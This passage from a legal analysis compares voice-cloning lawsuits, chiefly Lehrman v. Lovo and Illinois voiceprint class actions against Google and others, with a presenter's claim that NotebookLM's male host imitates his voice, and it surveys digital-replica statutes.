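The most similar lawsuit is *Lehrman v. Lovo*, which the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage brought in a New York federal court in May 2024. Lovo, based in Berkeley, California, sold synthetic narration to subscribers. In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. His *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025) recounts the facts as the actors alleged them, which he had to assume were true.

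Lovo approached both actors through Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, without giving its name. In October 2019, a user whom the actors identify as one of Lovo's founders asked Sage to read what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. He told her the recordings were for internal use only, and she earned $400. In May 2020, a Lovo employee paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and promised to use them only for research.

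In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast whose synthetic narrator sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling the voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". The actors allege that Kyle Snow was the default voice in Lovo's software, much as Greene says his voice is the default in NotebookLM.

The actors had far better evidence of where the voices came from than Greene has. When their lawyers complained in August 2023, Lovo replied that it had created both characters from the Fiverr recordings and had permission to do so. It had also played one of Sage's recordings beside her clone in a pitch to investors. Lovo's letter made it difficult to deny that the voices were the actors', but in July 2024 the company still argued that they had not plausibly shown this, according to Law360's *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc*.

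Google has made no such admission. Greene never recorded anything for the company, so he has no messages or invoices linking a particular recording to the product. He has to start with the resemblance and try to trace it back to his recordings.

| Claim against Lovo | Result in July 2025 | Would it help Greene? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived, because the Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings | No, he had no agreement with Google |
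| Copyright: playing Sage's actual recording to investors | Survived | Only if he owned a recording that Google had played |
| Copyright: training on the recordings | Failed, but the actors could try again | Only if he owned the recordings |
| Copyright: the clones' new speech | Failed, because imitating a voice doesn't copy a recording | No |
| Federal trademark law | Failed | Doubtful |
| New York's right-of-publicity statute | Survived | Yes, if New York law applied and the voice is his |
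| New York consumer protection law | Survived, because Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it may not have had | Only if Google misled its customers in a similar way |
| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Failed | He has pleaded California versions of two of them |

The training claim failed because the actors never explained what training is or how it works. Oetken thought they could easily fix this with public information about AI.

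Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* explains that the trademark claim failed because Oetken concluded that Lovo was selling the actors' voices as the product itself, while trademark law protects signs that identify where a product comes from. Google could describe the male host voice in the same way. Greene might answer that listeners wrongly think he endorses NotebookLM, a theory the Ninth Circuit accepted in Tom Waits's case. But he left federal trademark law out of his complaint, and including it would have made it easy for Google to move the case to federal court.

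### Does "voice" include a clone?

The most useful part of the ruling for Greene concerns sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which let people sue over commercial use of their voice without written consent. Lovo argued that these sections must not cover digital replicas of living people, because New York had passed a separate provision in 2021 for replicas of dead people.

Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait" under those sections, so the Legislature had no need to add living people. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait", since the word isn't tied to any particular medium. He also thought excluding clones would let companies take people's identities "without restraint".

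Google could make the same argument about section 3344. Greene could quote Oetken's reply, but it would be less persuasive in California. New York's courts had been reading "picture" and "portrait" broadly since 1913, but the Ninth Circuit took "voice" in California's statute to mean the person's actual voice.

Oetken also relied on the allegation that Lovo had copied the actors' voices "whole cloth", so he did not have to consider an actor who merely sounds like somebody else. New York has no common-law right of privacy, so a singer in Midler's position could win there only under the statute.

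Lehrman and Sage didn't have to be famous. They offered statements from people in their industry who recognised the clones, and Oetken found this more than enough at that stage.

Timing would have been a greater problem for Greene in New York, which allows only one year to bring such a claim. He sued sixteen months after Google launched Audio Overviews, within California's two-year limit. Oetken let the actors' claims continue partly because Lovo's software kept producing clips in their voices, which might count as new publications. Greene may want to cite this reasoning to seek damages for each podcast, but Oetken was deciding when a time limit starts, not how many awards a plaintiff can collect.

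### Lovo's bankruptcy

The actors filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked Oetken to dismiss the copyright claim about training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The two sides had until 5 May 2026 to finish gathering factual evidence. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on 27 May, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). In a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors.

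Oetken paused the case the next day, before a hearing planned for 16 June. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities presumably leave out most of what the actors hoped to win. They had proposed a class action that included other voice actors, so even a complete victory might have paid each person very little. Google can afford to pay Greene if he wins.

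### What counts as a voiceprint

Some speakers have instead sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 over the data that companies allegedly extract from their voices. The Act covers voiceprints as well as fingerprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. Most settlements under the Act have involved employers that used fingerprints to track working hours, Capitol News Illinois reported.

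In May 2026 a group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions in federal court in Chicago. Common Dreams lists the defendants as Adobe, Google and its parent Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Marin, Rogers and colleagues (2026) allege in the complaint against Google that the company extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech and used them to build several products, including Audio Overviews. Carol Marin and Philip Rogers are well-known Chicago broadcasters, and another of the seven plaintiffs, Yohance Lacour, won a Pulitzer Prize for an investigative podcast.

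The Illinois Act doesn't define "voiceprint". Marin and colleagues describe it as a mathematical record of the features that identify a speaker, such as pitch, timbre, accent and cadence. Speaker embeddings, such as those used to compute Greene's similarity scores, fit this description well.

It is less clear that training a speech model creates a voiceprint. The plaintiffs point to the tokens that SoundStream makes from a recording, which Google's researchers say capture "speaker characteristics". They allege that training then stores those characteristics in the model itself. AudioLM can continue a recording in the speaker's voice, which supports part of their claim. But an MP3 file also preserves what makes a speaker recognisable, and few people would call it a voiceprint. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if they could show that Google calculated something to tell speakers apart,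 perhaps to label who was talking in its training data.

### Google's and Meta's defences

Google had already made this objection in a separate Illinois lawsuit by musicians. In a brief filed on 8 June, Google (2026) argued that the musicians had not alleged that it "isolated or extracted" voiceprints, or that the data could identify them.

Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the broadcasters' and narrators' lawsuits in late July, MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors’ AI training suits* (2026), Google told Judge April Perry that it trains on licensed YouTube content and that the plaintiffs had alleged no facts showing that it extracts voiceprints. Meta told Judge Steven Seeger that nothing supported the claim that it had used their recordings. Google also objected that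 the plaintiffs hadn't identified which recordings were in its training data, according to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*

Greene has the same difficulty. The remark about YouTube is one of the company's few public statements about the source of its speech data. It doesn't show whether everyone who speaks in the videos gave written permission, because a person who uploads a video can license the recording without it. It also doesn't show whether Greene's broadcasts were among the videos.

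Rulings in other voiceprint cases give only limited guidance:

- In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to end an Illinois woman's claims against Meta, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. The two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. The case concerned users of its Messenger service rather than AI training, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026) explains.
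- In September Meta won the dismissal of a California voiceprint lawsuit because the judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data, according to Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*. Google would have trouble using that defence against Greene unless it could show that he had agreed to something similar.
- In November a judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the musician Jason Isbell and others over AI voiceprints and likenesses. The defendant is Suno, a company that generates songs. The Chicks and fifteen other acts have joined the case, according to Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*.

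Phil Rosen, an Alphabet shareholder, sued its directors and senior executives on 11 November 2026, alleging that they let the company use voiceprints, "including human speech and commercial voices", to develop AI. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaint names NotebookLM. Rosen relies on lawsuits brought by other people, so his allegation adds no independent evidence about Greene's recordings.

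### Inputs and outputs

Marin and the other plaintiffs say Google broke the Illinois Act when it collected their voiceprints. They could win that claim even if nothing Google makes sounds like them. Greene's claims are about what listeners hear, which is why Judge Breyer sent his case back to state court.

Suppose Google calculated a speaker embedding for everyone in its training data but built both hosts' voices entirely from recordings of hired actors. Marin might have a strong claim under Illinois law, even though neither host sounds like her. Greene would have a weak claim in California unless Google had chosen an actor to imitate him. If Google had instead hired a Greene impersonator and used no recordings of Greene himself, he would have a strong common-law claim but no voiceprint to sue over.

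Greene probably couldn't use the Illinois Act anyway, because he lives in California and the Act generally applies only to events that took place mostly in Illinois. All seven plaintiffs in Marin's case live in Illinois. If they win, the Act provides $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's data in the same way generally owes that person only one award.

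Marin and colleagues also bring a claim under Illinois's right-of-publicity statute, alleging that Google's products mimic them. This claim is closer to Greene's case, and he has better evidence here, because Mike Pesca and Jerome Socolovsky both recognised him in the male host before he sued. According to Shopifreaks, Google responds that the Illinois plaintiffs don't allege that Google makes a voice the public would recognise.

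Their lawsuit could still help Greene indirectly. They want a court order requiring Google to identify the sources of its voice training data and to destroy or retrain any model built on data it obtained unlawfully. If Google had to publish a list of sources, Greene could check it for his own programmes.

### Laws about digital replicas

Several newer laws deal directly with computer-made imitations. Two examples help show how far they go. In the first, a company clones a presenter's voice from his recordings without asking him. In the second, the company hires an actor whose natural voice happens to sound like a famous presenter's and makes a synthetic copy of the actor's voice.

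| Law | Status in late 2026 | Key words | Unauthorised clone of the presenter | Copy of an actor who happens to sound like him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | A sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual" | Covered | Uncertain |
| California's law on performers' contracts | In force since January 2025 | "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual" | No help without a contract | Can protect the actor, but not the presenter |
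| California's law on dead personalities | In force since January 2025 | Much the same definition | Covered only if he is dead | Uncertain, and only if the presenter is dead |
| New York's law on dead performers | In force since 2021 | So realistic that "a reasonable observer would believe" the person performed | Covered only if he is dead | Uncertain, and only if the presenter is dead |
| The federal NO FAKES Act | Still a bill | A "highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify | Covered | Uncertain |

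Tennessee's law would suit Greene better than section 3344 in one respect, because its definition of "voice" includes a "simulation", so he wouldn't have to argue that a synthetic copy is legally his actual voice. The law also applies to anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it. But Greene lives in California and sued there, so he would first have to persuade a judge that Tennessee law applied.

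The Tennessee law also covers software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A website selling clones of a famous singer's voice fits that description much better than NotebookLM, which mainly helps people work with documents.

The case of the actor is difficult because "attributable" could refer to whose voice it actually is or to whose voice listeners believe it is. A person who has seen the contract would attribute the voice to the actor, while a radio fan might attribute it to the presenter. The word "simulation" suggests that Tennessee's lawmakers had imitation in mind. The company could also say that it had permission from the only person whose voice it knew it was using.

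California's two laws don't give Greene a claim, because he is alive and never signed a contract with Google. New York's rules for dead performers don't help him either. A living person there has to rely on sections 50 and 51, as Lehrman and Sage did.

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right to control digital replicas of one's voice and appearance. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Under the bill, a company would generally be liable only if it knew it was offering an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. A company that hired an actor in good faith would have a strong defence at first. That defence would be less clear after the famous presenter complained, because the company would then know about the resemblance but might still believe the voice was its actor's.

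### The hired actor's interest

If Google's account is true, a professional actor who is not a party to Greene's lawsuit sold the use of his own voice. A ruling that this voice sounds too much like Greene's could make other companies reluctant to hire him.

A rule based on resemblance alone would affect many actors. In Tang and Groh's experiment, most listeners heard one person in 11% of the pairs of different but broadly similar speakers. Suppose an actor has an 11% chance of being confused with each of twenty famous men of his age and accent, and that these chances are independent. His chance of sounding like at least one of them would be:

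1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90

The chances wouldn't be independent, and twenty is an arbitrary number, but an actor with a fairly ordinary voice could easily resemble somebody famous. The actress behind OpenAI's "Sky" voice lost that role after Scarlett Johansson complained, although no court had found that OpenAI did anything wrong.

Famous people can fairly object to a rule that depends on intent, because a false association can hurt them just as much when the resemblance is accidental, and because a careful company could look for a soundalike without writing down whose voice it wanted. But a jury can infer intent from other evidence, such as a casting director rejecting every actor until one sounded like Greene. Requiring some such evidence seems fairer than letting the more famous of two similar speakers control the use of both voices. If the resemblance is accidental, the company could credit the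 actor, with his consent, which would correct listeners' mistake and let him keep the work.

The actor may also need protection from the company that hired him. California's law on performers' contracts can make a clause unenforceable if it lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The law covers new performances from January 2025, so it could affect recent Audio Overviews even if Google hired its actor earlier. Google might reply that the law doesn't apply because nobody would have paid him to record millions of personalised podcasts in person.

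For some of its voice-cloning products, Google requires each speaker to record a statement beginning "I am the owner of this voice", according to Marin and colleagues. Nothing public shows whether Google asked the NotebookLM actor to do this. If it did, the recording would be evidence of his consent and a sample of his natural voice.
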